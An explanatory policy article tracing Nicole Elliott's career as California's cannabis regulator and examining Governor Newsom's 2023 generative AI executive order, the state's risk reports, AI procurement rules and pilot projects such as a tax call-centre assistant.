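# Nicole Elliott and California's Generative AI Executive Order under Governor Newsom

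## Who Nicole Elliott is and what the record shows of her role

Nicole Elliott is a California public official who ran the state's Department of Cannabis Control (DCC), which licenses and polices legal cannabis businesses, from July 2021 until the end of 2025. She held that job when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 (the 2023 order) on 6 September 2023, directing state agencies to study, buy and test generative AI under set rules. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. No known public document describes Elliott as Newsom's technology adviser or credits her with drafting the order or with the work that followed. Her documented career is in city government and cannabis regulation, and other people held the state's technology posts.

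An executive order of this kind is a written instruction from the governor to the departments under him. Newsom can use one to make a department write a report, meet a deadline, try out a tool or change how it buys things, but not to make law for private companies, at least outside a declared emergency. New duties for companies need a statute, normally a bill that both houses of the Legislature pass and the governor signs. A later governor can withdraw an order without asking the Legislature.

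An executive order still has some influence over companies because the state is a very large customer. A governor who sets conditions on procurement (how government chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services) sets them for every company that wants the state's business. Companies that don't want that business can ignore the conditions, so the argument over safety duties for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) became an argument about legislation.

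The DCC is one of the departments under the governor, so Elliott received the same general instructions from Newsom as every other department head. The DCC also has an AI tool for cannabis packaging, but neither fact means that she helped write the state's AI policy.

### From City Hall to the cannabis department

Two notices from the California Governor's Office outline Elliott's career. *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 7.13.21* (2021) dates from the day Newsom made her DCC director, and *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.22.26* (2026) came almost five years later. They agree on the jobs and the dates. The second is better evidence on whether she had an AI role, because Newsom's staff wrote it well after the 2023 order and it lists no technology or AI post. A summary of posts would not show a one-off contribution, but it would be odd for one to omit a job as the governor's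 technology adviser.

Elliott began working in Newsom's office in 2009, when he was mayor of San Francisco. According to the Comstock's profile *Nicole Elliott*, she started as an intern and tended bar to make ends meet. By the end of 2010 she had worked as a policy assistant in the budget office, as director of scheduling and as a deputy liaison to the city's Board of Supervisors. From 2011 to 2017 she worked for the next mayor, Edwin Lee, in jobs that included director of legislative and government affairs.

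Elliott began working on cannabis licensing for San Francisco in 2017. California voters had legalised recreational use the previous November through a ballot measure, Proposition 64, and legal sales were due to start in 2018, so the city needed a licensing system quickly. She worked on it first as a project manager and then as director of the city's Office of Cannabis, where she stayed until 2019.

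Newsom became governor in January 2019. In February he made Elliott senior adviser on cannabis in the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development. *'Long process that is nowhere near perfect'* (2019), an MJBizDaily interview with her from that August, gives the February date. The cannabis post is the only one in either official notice that has her advising Newsom as governor. The 2026 notice places it only "in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom", so someone who reads only that notice could think the job was broader than it was.

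At the time, three state bodies regulated cannabis: the food and agriculture department handled growers, the public health department handled manufacturers, and a separate bureau handled shops, distributors and testing laboratories. Elliott advised Newsom to merge them, according to Comstock's, though she did not at first picture herself leading the merged department. The DCC was created in July 2021. Newsom appointed her its first director on July 13, at a salary of $204,929, and the state Senate later confirmed her 34–0, Cannabis Business Times reported in *California Confirms New Director of Department of Cannabis Control*.

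The evidence for September 2023 comes from before and after that month. In July 2023 the state auditor's office wrote to the DCC's director about a $100 million grant programme meant to help 17 cities and counties move cannabis businesses from provisional to annual licences. The full audit, *Cannabis Business Licensing* (California State Auditor, 2024), found the DCC's oversight inadequate. The department had by then fixed some of the problems, and it agreed or partly agreed with most of the recommendations. In February 2024 the cover of the DCC's *Department of Cannabis Control Annual Report 2024* (2024) listed Elliott as director. The report covers the year to June 2023, in which the DCC issued 1,433 licences, renewed 10,272 and received 5,587 complaints about licensees. The cover also places the DCC under the Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency, whereas most of the work under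 the 2023 order fell to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps).

The governor's office also issues charts of the executive branch that name each department head. The California Governor's Office charts of 17 December 2024 and 7 March 2025 both list Elliott at the DCC. She announced her departure on LinkedIn on Friday 31 October 2025. MJBizDaily's *California cannabis czar announces departure* (2025) reported the following Monday that she would leave at the end of the year. A line under the headline dates her directorship from 2022, but the article itself gives 2021, which matches the appointment notice. The California Governor's Office (2025) chart dated 4 November still lists her as director.

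Newsom announced Clint Kellum as Elliott's successor on 26 November 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces appointments 11.26.2025*, 2025). Kellum had been her chief deputy since earlier that year, and he appears as director on the July 2026 chart from the California Governor's Office (2026). Elliott's next public post was on the California Water Commission, to which Newsom appointed her in April 2026. The position requires Senate confirmation, pays $100 a day and is unrelated to technology policy.

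### What she has said about regulation, and what critics said of hers

Elliott's public statements are about how to regulate a newly legal industry. In the 2019 interview, when legal sales were 20 months old, she called the move to a legal market "a long process that is nowhere near perfect right now". She listed Newsom's priorities as access to licences, thoughtful enforcement, and help for the people and communities that the war on drugs had harmed. She wanted lower barriers for small companies, but warned that "once bureaucracy is built, it's really challenging to undo". She added that officials could not make some changes by administrative action and would need wider agreement.

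As director, she described California's legal market to Comstock's as "a massive social experiment". She judged its success by whether legitimate businesses could operate without fear of enforcement and whether the tax money reached communities. In an undated California Department of Cannabis Control release on simpler rules for growers, she argued that the regulations must evolve along with the industry. "Building public trust is hard work," she wrote in her 2025 farewell post, adding that it is even harder in real time, under scrutiny, in an industry that keeps changing.

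Elliott was talking about cannabis in all of these remarks, though several would fit into a speech about AI almost unchanged. She has made no known statement on AI policy, and her views on licensing cannabis growers and shops don't show what she would want for software.

The heaviest criticism of her record also concerned trust. Legal cannabis costs more than illegal cannabis in California, and buyers are supposed to get a tested product for the extra money. In 2024 the Los Angeles Times and the newsletter WeedWeek bought legal products in shops and sent them to private laboratories. More than half had pesticide levels above state limits or federal standards for tobacco. In *California's cannabis regulator is failing the legal marijuana market* (2024), the Times editorial board blamed the DCC for letting contaminated products carry a certificate of safety. The state relied on laboratories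 that cannabis producers paid, and one laboratory's co-founder had sent the DCC 77 complaints about contaminated products between October and May. The first recall over pesticides came 41 days after the complaints.

Elliott told the board in a statement that her department, created only in 2021, had been scaling up its testing, oversight and enforcement. The figures support her claim of an increase. The DCC had issued 28 recalls by late July 2024, compared with eight in the previous two years combined, and over the past year it had fined 13 laboratories or suspended or revoked their licences. The board acknowledged the improvement but maintained its complaint, because some recalls came months after a laboratory had reported a problem and after customers had bought the products. Both points seem fair, since the DCC was enforcing more, but from a very low base, and much of the increase came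 late. Some people in the trade were kinder when Elliott resigned. Ben Larson, who runs the ingredients company Vertosa and had often criticised the wider system, told her that building the rules from nothing had been "a nearly impossible task".

### Who held the technology posts

Amy Tong was secretary of GovOps when Newsom signed the 2023 order. She had spent about 30 years in state government, much of it in charge of technology. Governor Jerry Brown made her acting state chief information officer in 2016, and Newsom reappointed her in 2020. She led GovOps from March 2022 to March 2025, according to Industry Insider — California's *Tong on New Senior Counselor Role*, then handed over to Nick Maduros and became senior counselor to the governor, a job she described as "focusing on government efficiency, tech and innovation". If anyone on the record fits the phrase "Newsom's technology adviser",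 it is Tong in that post, which she took up 18 months after the order.

All three charts from December 2024 to November 2025 list Liana Bailey-Crimmins as director of the California Department of Technology (CDT), the state's central information technology department. She was also the state's chief information officer, and Jonathan Porat was its chief technology officer. Porat stepped down in April 2026 after nearly three and a half years at CDT, as Fox-Sowell reported in *California names former 18F official as chief technology officer* (2026), so he had arrived around the end of 2022, before Newsom signed the order. Bailey-Crimmins retired, and Christopher Given took over her posts that same April. In August 2026 Newsom gave Porat's old job to Ayushi Roy, who had directed state and local technology work at 18F, a now-closed federal digital services agency.

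In February 2025, CDT gained another senior post related to AI when Newsom appointed Vera Zakem as state chief technology innovation officer. Hendrix, in *An Interview with California's New Chief Technology Innovation Officer* (2025), described the role as central to the state's approach to AI and digital services.

The charts also have a block for the governor's senior staff, including the chief of staff, the cabinet secretary and the legal affairs secretary. Tong joins that block in March 2025. None of the three charts lists Elliott there, and her name appears only beside the DCC. The charts are decent evidence of what her job was but weaker evidence of what else she may have done, because the earliest dates from 15 months after the order and no chart can rule out that someone in Newsom's office once asked a department head for an opinion. A memo, meeting record or acknowledgement with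 her name on it would suggest she was involved in the order.

Another Elliott, Jason, did work in the governor's office. He was Newsom's deputy chief of staff until the summer of 2024, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *California legal weed industry in tumult after Times pesticide investigation* (2024). Like Nicole Elliott, he had worked in San Francisco's City Hall under Newsom and Lee. He founded a consulting firm, Versus Solutions, in July 2024, and is the California Policy Fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

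Jason Elliott's fellowship gives him a kind of documented link to AI policy that Nicole Elliott lacks, but it is not evidence that he wrote the 2023 order. In its profile *Jason Elliott*, Stanford HAI describes him as a deputy chief of staff who advised Newsom on a variety of policy issues and led the administration's work on housing and homelessness for several years, but does not mention the order.

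## The 2023 order and the state's studies of risk

Newsom argued for the order by saying that government should understand generative AI before regulating it, and could start by studying how it uses the technology itself. In May 2023, he had told a Los Angeles conference that "the biggest mistake" politicians can make is to assert themselves "without first seeking to understand", a remark that the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* quoted on the day he signed the order. In his statement that day, published in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order*, he said "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside" and compared the technology to the arrival of the internet.

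Newsom also had reason to keep the AI industry in the state. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) states that 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California and describes advances that AI could bring in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. It also calls for guardrails against bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination, on the grounds that governing a technology early limits abuse and spreads the benefits more fairly. Governing early is somewhat at odds with the advice to understand the technology first. Newsom dealt with this by acting early but imposing new duties only on the state itself.

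### What the order required

The order has seven numbered directives.

| Directive | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GovOps, CDT, the Office of Data and Innovation, the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development | Report on the most useful applications of generative AI in government and on its risks | 60 days (5 November 2023) |
| 2 | The state's cybersecurity and threat assessment centres, with CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol | Analyse threats to energy infrastructure and plan similar studies of other infrastructure | March 2024 |
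| 3 | Mainly GovOps, CDT and the Department of General Services; every department for the inventory and trials | Write buying guidelines, study effects on vulnerable communities, set up sandboxes (closed environments for testing tools), list high-risk uses, consider trials | November 2023 to January 2025 |
| 4 | The agencies writing the guidelines, reports and training | Consult the Legislature, state employees' organisations and marginalised communities | None |
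| 5 | GovOps, the human resources department and the labour agency, with CDT on training | Train state workers and set criteria for judging AI's effect on them | July 2024 for training, 1 January 2025 for the criteria |
| 6 | The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, with GovOps | Seek a partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford and hold a joint summit | Summit in 2024 |
| 7 | Lawyers for every agency, department and board | Review how generative AI affects the rules they administer and recommend changes | None |

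Newsom assigned the order's general duties to all agencies and departments "subject to my authority". That included the Department of Cannabis Control (DCC), but not the Legislature, the courts or separately elected officials such as the attorney general.

As head of the DCC, Elliott therefore had several duties under the order. Her department had to appoint a senior manager, who had 60 days to send CDT a list of the department's high-risk uses of generative AI and then had to keep the list current. The DCC also had to consider where AI tools might improve its work and, by July 2024, whether to try one out, in consultation with the state workforce. Its lawyers had to consider what the technology meant for cannabis regulation. Several of these duties were only to consider something, so a department that considered a trial and decided against it had complied. None of them required a director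 to contribute to statewide AI policy, although the agencies writing the first report had to collaborate with other departments.

Some observers thought the order added little. Symon (2023), in *Gov. Newsom Signs Executive Order Over AI Development Throughout California*, quoted Meghan Lewis, a technology consultant in Los Angeles, who said that much of it was "either already being done or was likely to happen anyway". William Kapoor, a researcher on technology in government, told Symon that agencies had wanted to use AI for some time but knew it was too political to adopt without a proper check. Neither named an existing project that matched any of the order's directives. Their criticism is plausible for the trials, which departments might well have run anyway, but less so for a statewide inventory or a study of threats to the power grid.

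Under its last clause, the order also creates no rights or benefits that anyone can enforce in court against the state, its officers or its employees. If a department skipped its inventory, or let a chatbot turn down applications without review, the people affected could sue only under some other law. Enforcing the order was up to Newsom and the officials under him.

Jim Steyer, chief executive of the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, told the Los Angeles Times that the state needed major protections and that "you have to do that legislatively". He was right about one of the harms that worried his organisation, child sexual abuse imagery, because an executive order can do little about it.

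Darrell West, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the same paper that when one large state acts, companies have to come along "whether they want to or not". A few days later, Brookings' *California charts the future of AI* (2023) argued that companies can't make 50 versions of a product for 50 states, so without national rules they will build what a very large customer specifies and sell it everywhere.

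The commentary cites California's $310.8 billion budget, but most of that money doesn't buy software, so the figure overstates the state's leverage. The argument also depends on what the state asks for. If California requires a model to pass a bias test, the supplier may well sell that model to everyone. But if the state tells its own staff to label AI-written letters, the supplier has nothing to change. West's mechanism could improve the tools governments buy, but it would do much less about the harms Steyer had in mind, many of which come from products the state would never buy.

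### The inventory of high-risk uses

The order's main example of a high-risk use is generative AI that helps make a consequential decision about someone's access to essential goods or services. Five weeks after signing the order, Newsom signed AB 302, which requires CDT to compile a broader inventory and report on it to the Legislature every year. The bill covers any automated decision system, including older statistical scoring tools, that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect. Its examples are decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

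The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded replies from 198 of 204 state bodies, including the DCC, and none reported a high-risk system. A year later, the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use. Three belonged to the prisons department, and one of those scores people from 1 to 5 on the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the department's community re-entry programmes. California State University had two. One monitors students during exams, and the other looks for AI-written essays and, according to the university, may wrongly flag non-native English writers. The sixth looks for fraud in unemployment claims. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the state had failed to disclose some of these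 systems the year before.

The method probably explains much of the change. Each body decides for itself whether a system meets the definition, and for the second report CDT interviewed those that had answered yes. A department that wrongly answers no may get no follow-up. The inventory under the 2023 order has the same weakness, because it also relies on a manager in each department to recognise a high-risk use.

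Only two of the eight entries in the second report describe tools that run on generative AI. One is a university experiment in screening job applicants, which ended in October 2025. The other is the DCC's Cannabis Product Image Analyzer, which CDT listed as in development. A user uploads a picture of a package, and an OpenAI model checks it against the department's rules on packaging that attracts children. The California State Auditor's *Department of Cannabis Control* (2025) had found that unclear rules and weak enforcement made it harder for the DCC to identify such packaging. Lange's *California Cannabis Regulators Launch AI Packaging Compliance Tool* reports that the department introduced the tool ten months after the audit, by which time Elliott had left. Work on it may well have begun while she was director, but the inventory entry names no individual.

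The DCC tested the analyzer on hundreds of images and found its results "very comparable" to those of its inspectors. The department gave no error rate, so a licensee can't tell how often the tool passes a package that an inspector would reject. CDT reviewed the DCC's risk assessment, and the DCC plans quarterly checks. A business that disagrees with a result can email to ask for a human review. These precautions are sensible, but a business will ask for a review only if it realises the tool has made a mistake.

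### The November 2023 report

The first study came out on 21 November 2023, about two weeks after the 60-day deadline. Newsom called it an "important first step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government*. The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) acknowledges "extensive collaboration" but lists no individual contributors.

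The report first distinguishes generative AI from what it calls conventional AI. A conventional system does a job its designers chose in advance, such as recognising images or flagging unusual transactions, and they can measure how often it is right. Generative systems run on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models whose training data can span the internet. These systems produce new content in response to free-form requests, and people usually have to judge its quality. This is awkward for a government because a fluent answer about someone's benefits may be false, and no single accuracy score will reveal the error.

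The distinction between generative and conventional AI is less clear than the report's comparison table suggests. The table lists neural networks under generative AI and rules and decision trees under conventional AI, but a later passage includes neural networks among conventional models too. The report first presents fraud detection as an example of conventional AI and later as a promising use of generative AI.

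The agencies sorted the possible benefits into six groups:

- summarising and classifying material, such as public comments on a policy
- tailoring services to different people, for example by finding groups who are missing out on a programme
- translating documents and converting them into formats such as audio or braille
- writing and explaining software, including the conversion of old COBOL programs into modern languages
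- finding patterns in large datasets, such as signs of a cyberattack or of damage to infrastructure
- reducing environmental costs, for instance through shorter routes for state vehicles

These were candidates for trials, and the agencies reported no measured savings for any of them. The environmental uses look the weakest, because planning a bus route doesn't require a system that generates text or pictures. The people the agencies consulted also raised generative AI's own environmental impact.

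The agencies grouped the risks into eight categories. Seven came from the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology: validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, security and resiliency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. The agencies added the eighth, effects on workers. Within each category, they asked whether generative AI shares a risk with older AI, amplifies it or creates it, a scheme they adapted from IBM.

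Among security risks, the agencies classed data breaches as shared, because any AI system can suffer one. They classed data poisoning, in which bad material gets into the data a model learns from, as amplified, partly because larger and more varied training sets leave more openings for bad actors. Prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that manipulates the model into doing something undesirable, is a new risk. Other new risks on the list include confident false statements, known as hallucinations, and help for people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The agencies also warned against trusting a model's account of its own reasoning, because research had found that such accounts can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

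A department could use this classification to work out which of its existing safeguards still apply, but not to decide which risks matter most, because the agencies put the categories in "no particular order or weight" and did not estimate likelihoods. The list of new safety risks includes both help with a biological weapon and occasional profanity in a model's output.

The report defines high-risk uses as AB 302 does, by the decision the system is used for rather than the size or power of the model. A chatbot would meet the definition if it helped decide who gets health care, but not if it drafted a leaflet. Newsom relied on a similar distinction in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models.

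The agencies wanted oversight to increase with risk. They thought routine monitoring was enough for low-risk tools, and for moderate-risk ones they wanted short evaluations comparing the work with and without the tool. High-risk tools need assessment before release, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. They also need monitoring after release, a way for the public to appeal, and a check on whether the state needs the tool at all. The agencies wanted a human reviewer wherever AI contributes to a decision on eligibility for a public programme. They did not define the boundary between low and moderate risk, where a busy department would probably most want help.

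The report also set rules for state employees to follow until the buying guidelines arrived. Staff could use only AI tools the state provided, on equipment it had approved, and could never enter state or residents' data into a free public service such as ChatGPT. They had to explain in plain language what part AI played in a service and disclose any content it had generated. They also had to check the output for accuracy and paraphrase it instead of copying it. The advice to paraphrase is odd because rewording a false statement doesn't correct it and makes AI's role harder to spot.

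### Threats to power, water and communications

The order's directive on energy infrastructure comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It required two centres within the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to analyse how generative AI could threaten the state's energy supply, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The centres had to give Newsom a classified briefing and, where they could do so without revealing secrets, make public recommendations. These had to cover how to test and monitor AI systems for unintended behaviour and how to keep them "under effective human control". The wording seems to cover both attackers who use AI against the grid and AI systems that act in ways their operators didn't intend.

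Little about the results is public. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) told the state Senate that Cal OES had been analysing energy risks with frontier model companies and had brought power providers together to share information about threats and security strategies. He ordered the same assessment for water and then for communications. The California Governor's Office said the same day, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), that the water study would take place in the coming year and the communications study shortly after.

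Neither document gives any findings. They don't identify the threats that the analysts thought credible or the changes that the power companies agreed to make, and they mention no public recommendations on human control. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses in the grid would help an attacker, but it also means that outsiders can't check the quality of the work.

SB 896, the bill Newsom was signing, could have made the process more open than it did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) analyzes a July 2024 draft that would have put most of the order into law, including the inventory, and sent the infrastructure analysis to the Legislature as well as the governor. The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), dropped the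 inventory, the buying guidelines and the training. The infrastructure analysis now covers all critical infrastructure, but Cal OES must perform it only "as appropriate", and legislators get only a yearly high-level summary.

The act kept the requirement that department lawyers review the effects of generative AI. It also added a requirement that departments disclose when they use generative AI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits, and explain how to reach a human employee. Unlike the order, these provisions will stay in force unless the Legislature changes them.

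Legislators may not have received the required yearly summary. Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, has several cybersecurity reports under 2025 but no summary on generative AI, and nothing under 2026. But Cal OES may have sent the summary without posting it, or included it in another report.

In August 2026, Newsom announced a programme that will use AI to find weaknesses in networks, harden them and respond to attacks, along with an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). By then, leading developers had disclosed that their systems could carry out sophisticated cyber operations on their own in controlled tests. The announcement presents the programme as building on the 2023 order and cites a suspected Iran-linked operation against more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota.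 It gives no results from California's own assessments of water and communications.

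## How California buys and tests generative AI

Darrell West's argument that companies must go along with a large state holds only if the state asks its suppliers for something they wouldn't otherwise provide. California sets its requirements in general rules for buying generative AI, first issued in March 2024, and in individual contracts. The rules mostly govern how departments behave, while the contracts require more of vendors. However, a vendor may be a consultancy that builds its product on another company's model.

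### The March 2024 guidelines

GovOps' *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024) covers both intentional and incidental purchases. In an intentional purchase, a department sets out to buy a generative tool. In an incidental one, the tool comes with another product or service, as when a software supplier adds a chatbot to a program the department already has, or a consultant uses one to draft a report. Incidental purchases are probably harder to control, because nobody in the department has decided to buy AI. GovOps and its partner agencies therefore applied the rules to contracts of every type and value. They also barred buying methods that skip a written solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid.

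A department that wants a generative AI tool must start by identifying a business need. It must also research the market and talk to the employees who would use the tool. The California Department of Technology's companion guide, *State of California Generative AI Toolkit for Procurement, Use, and Training*, also requires departments to explain why generative AI would help more than conventional AI or ordinary data analysis.

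The department's chief information officer then fills in a standard risk assessment and rates the project low, moderate or high risk. The rating depends on the tool, the data behind it and its intended use. Since 1 July 2024, a low-risk purchase has needed only the department's own checks. For anything riskier, the department must write a plan for reducing the risk and consult CDT before it invites bids or signs a contract.

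The toolkit has a flow chart to help departments choose a rating, which partly fills the gap that the 2023 report left between low and moderate risk. But departments still rate their own projects, and an official in a hurry has a reason to choose "low". The news site CalMatters reported that the state's first inventory of high-risk systems relied on the same kind of self-assessment and missed some. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because state law exempts the completed forms from disclosure.

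Every solicitation must require bidders to disclose any generative AI in their product or service, including a subcontractor's, and to complete a factsheet about it. Under the standard clause, a company that fails to do so risks disqualification and possibly a voided contract, although a later passage in the toolkit says only that such a bid "may be deemed nonresponsive". The rule gives a department a chance to catch incidental purchases of generative AI, but it doesn't ensure that the product is good.

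CDT's approval matters most for the contract terms. After a consultation, CDT can attach conditions or require special provisions, which the department can't alter without permission. For moderate- and high-risk tools, CDT must approve the use of those provisions before the department releases a solicitation. Neither the guidelines nor the toolkit sets a minimum level of accuracy or safety for a model, so each department must set its own.

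Training starts with executives and with legal, labour and privacy specialists, then moves to programme and technical staff and finally to everyone else. A course for purchasing officials opened on 29 March 2024. General training for state employees followed in July, which met the 2023 order's deadline.

After the purchase, a contract manager must keep checking the tool's output for errors, fabrications and bias, with help from someone who has technical training. If the supplier adds AI or changes the underlying technology, the department must reassess the risk. Meredith Lee of UC Berkeley told Fortune (2024) that it was "really crucial" for people to be able to revisit deployments. The agencies did not specify how often a department should check or how many errors should end a contract.

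### The tax department's call-centre assistant

The best-documented purchase is an assistant for the call centre of the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA), which collects sales, fuel, tobacco and cannabis taxes. In 2022–23 the centre answered more than 660,000 calls, 127,000 chat messages and 17,000 emails, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. Agents often spend a long time searching guides and manuals, and some callers hang up before getting an answer.

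The state put this problem to companies in January 2024, two months before the guidelines appeared, so the purchase helped test the method while the agencies were still writing it. CDTFA chose two companies, SymSoft Solutions and Ignyte Group, and agreed to pay each $1 to build and test a prototype. CDTFA's *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024) with SymSoft allowed up to six months of testing in CDT's sandbox and required a trial in which up to 50 staff used the tool for 15 business days. To pass, SymSoft had to reach at least 95% accuracy in the documents its tool retrieved or produced (the agreement calls this "document result accuracy") and show that agents responded faster with the tool. The company also had to block sensitive data and log failed queries.

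GovOps (2025) reported that the trials used real but publicly available data. This protected taxpayers' privacy, but it probably made the test easier than handling calls from people who explain their situations unclearly.

West's argument depends on specifications like the 95% target. However, the target applied to SymSoft's product, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the agreement called for a model that was already trained. SymSoft could try to meet the target by improving its search software and instructions, and Anthropic didn't have to change anything.

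Hollingsworth (2025) obtained a December 2024 report on the trial for *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*. The accuracy of SymSoft's tool fell by 6% in the first phase and rose by 4% in the second. Her article doesn't give the starting accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the tool reached 95%. Agents worried that newer colleagues wouldn't notice a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all wanted the tool to be at least as accurate as a human, and many wanted it to be nearly perfect.

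CDTFA picked SymSoft anyway and signed a 12-month contract for $444,600. Its announcement, *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025), credited the pilot with shortening the average inquiry but gave no figure. The tool went live on 22 August 2025. A few weeks later, Thor Dunn, who runs the call centre, said in GovTech's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* that an initial analysis had found it saved 1.5% of the time agents spent on calls. CDTFA estimated that this could let it answer over 10,000 more calls a year.

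Dunn called this a major improvement, but it is small compared with what the department hoped for. The centre has about 120 agents, so 1.5% of their time equals the work of fewer than two full-time staff. The contract costs about $44 for each of 10,000 extra calls. Call volume rises by over 50% in peak filing months, when CDTFA temporarily brings in 280 staff from other work. The department hoped the tool would make this unnecessary, but a 1.5% saving is too small for that. A later measurement could look much better, because the figure comes from an early analysis, when only about a quarter of the agents had started using the tool, and the models behind such products have improved a great deal since.

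During a call, the system transcribes the conversation, removes personal information, identifies the question, searches CDTFA's material and drafts an answer that cites its source. The agent decides whether to use the answer. If it is wrong and the agent misses the error, the taxpayer may owe tax, interest and penalties, because CDTFA excuses people who relied on its written advice but not those who relied on what an agent said.

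CDTFA told Hollingsworth that taxpayers would not receive the tool's answers in writing. But CDTFA's announcement described agents using the tool for live chat and email as well as calls. A taxpayer with a chat transcript might have the evidence CDTFA requires, but a caller would not.

Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, called the assistant an "extremely high-risk use case". CDT's 2026 inventory doesn't list it. This fits the legal definition, since an agent who explains tax law isn't deciding anyone's access to a service, but a tool outside that definition can still cost people money.

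SEIU Local 1000, the union that represents CDTFA's staff, supported the project in the governor's April 2025 announcement and asked for strong safeguards. Five months later its president, Anica Walls, complained that management told the union about AI projects too late for employees to influence them. A GovOps spokesman replied that labour representatives had met state teams more than a dozen times about the 2023 order. Both accounts could be true, because a union can attend many meetings about a policy and still have little say in the design of one tool.

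### The road trials, Poppy and the packaging tool

CDTFA's project was one of five that the state began in spring 2024 under a total of ten $1 contracts. Three of the projects moved on to paid contracts worth $3.9 million in total, but the two on translation and health facility inspections did not. This may mean the trials filtered out weak ideas, but the state would have to publish the results for anyone to know whether the obstacle was accuracy, cost or something else.

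The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) signed both of the other paid contracts, which together cost about $3.5 million. *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (Governor of California, 2025) describes them. Accenture uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service to analyse traffic data, predict bottlenecks and detect incidents sooner. Deloitte uses Google's Gemini to look for places where pedestrians and cyclists are at risk and to recommend safety improvements, which Caltrans reviews before acting.

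The announcement gives no measured effect on congestion or injuries. It reports that the tools "uncovered patterns" and developed solutions, a description that would fit almost any analysis. Eleven months later, the governor's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* nevertheless listed "reducing highway congestion, improving roadway safety" among the ways generative AI was making Californians' lives better. To support that claim, Caltrans would need to compare roads where it acted on the tools' advice with similar roads where it didn't.

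Poppy, an assistant that CDT built in-house for state employees, has had many more users. The pilot ran from 29 September 2025 to 30 June 2026 and was free for departments, which could each enrol up to 100 people, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot*. GovTech reported that Poppy gives staff access to ten models through one system and that they use it for jobs such as drafting documents and researching policy. It became available across state government on 1 July 2026. The California Department of Technology's announcement, *Poppy* (2026), gives the pilot's size as more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments, while the department's separate *Poppy* web page gives it as more than 2,800 in 67.

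CDT said pilot users reported saving time on high-volume tasks, but it gave no figures. Self-reported savings are also weak evidence, because people may not count the time they spend correcting a draft. CDT scheduled all data in the pilot system for permanent deletion from 1 October 2026, after giving users time to export it. Deletion is sensible for privacy, but anyone who evaluates the pilot now will depend on what CDT and the departments chose to keep.

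Departments that use Poppy don't have to choose a vendor, run a security review or complete their own risk assessment. In a request for $1 million for 2026–27, the California Department of Technology (CDT) argued that without a shared service, departments would turn to off-the-shelf products with too little oversight. This is a good argument for a central tool. The drawback is that CDT both built Poppy and runs the state's risk consultations, and it decided that Poppy didn't need to go through its full project approval process.

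The DCC's packaging image analyser, released in June 2026, gives its results directly to the public, while at the tax department an agent reads the model's answer first. The DCC tested the tool by comparing its results with those of inspectors. But the state auditor had criticised the packaging rules as unclear, so inspectors may disagree about a package, and a tool that matches them could repeat their mistakes.

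### What the state delivered, and when

The agencies finished all the main documents the 2023 order required, but the five below all missed their deadlines. The publication dates of the later documents come from the State of California's *Reports*.

| Document | Deadline | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | 5 November 2023 | 21 November 2023 | About two weeks |
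| Buying guidelines | January 2024 | March 2024 | About two months |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | July 2024 | December 2024 | About five months |
| Updated approval, procurement and contract terms | January 2025 | February 2025 | About one month |
| Criteria for effects on state workers | 1 January 2025 | July 2025 | About six months |

A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for rules on a technology this new, but the two longest delays are more of a problem. Newsom wanted the guidelines on vulnerable communities to inform whether and how a department deploys a tool, but they came out seven months after the state announced its first trials. The workforce criteria came out three months after the state announced the three paid contracts.

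The criteria might not have made much difference even if they had been issued on time. GovOps' *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) uses a federal framework for managing staff and includes questions for leaders about how a tool has affected strategy, talent management, performance culture and evaluation. The advice under these headings, which includes updating training plans and documenting work processes, is reasonable, but most of it would apply to any new software.

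### The orders of 2026

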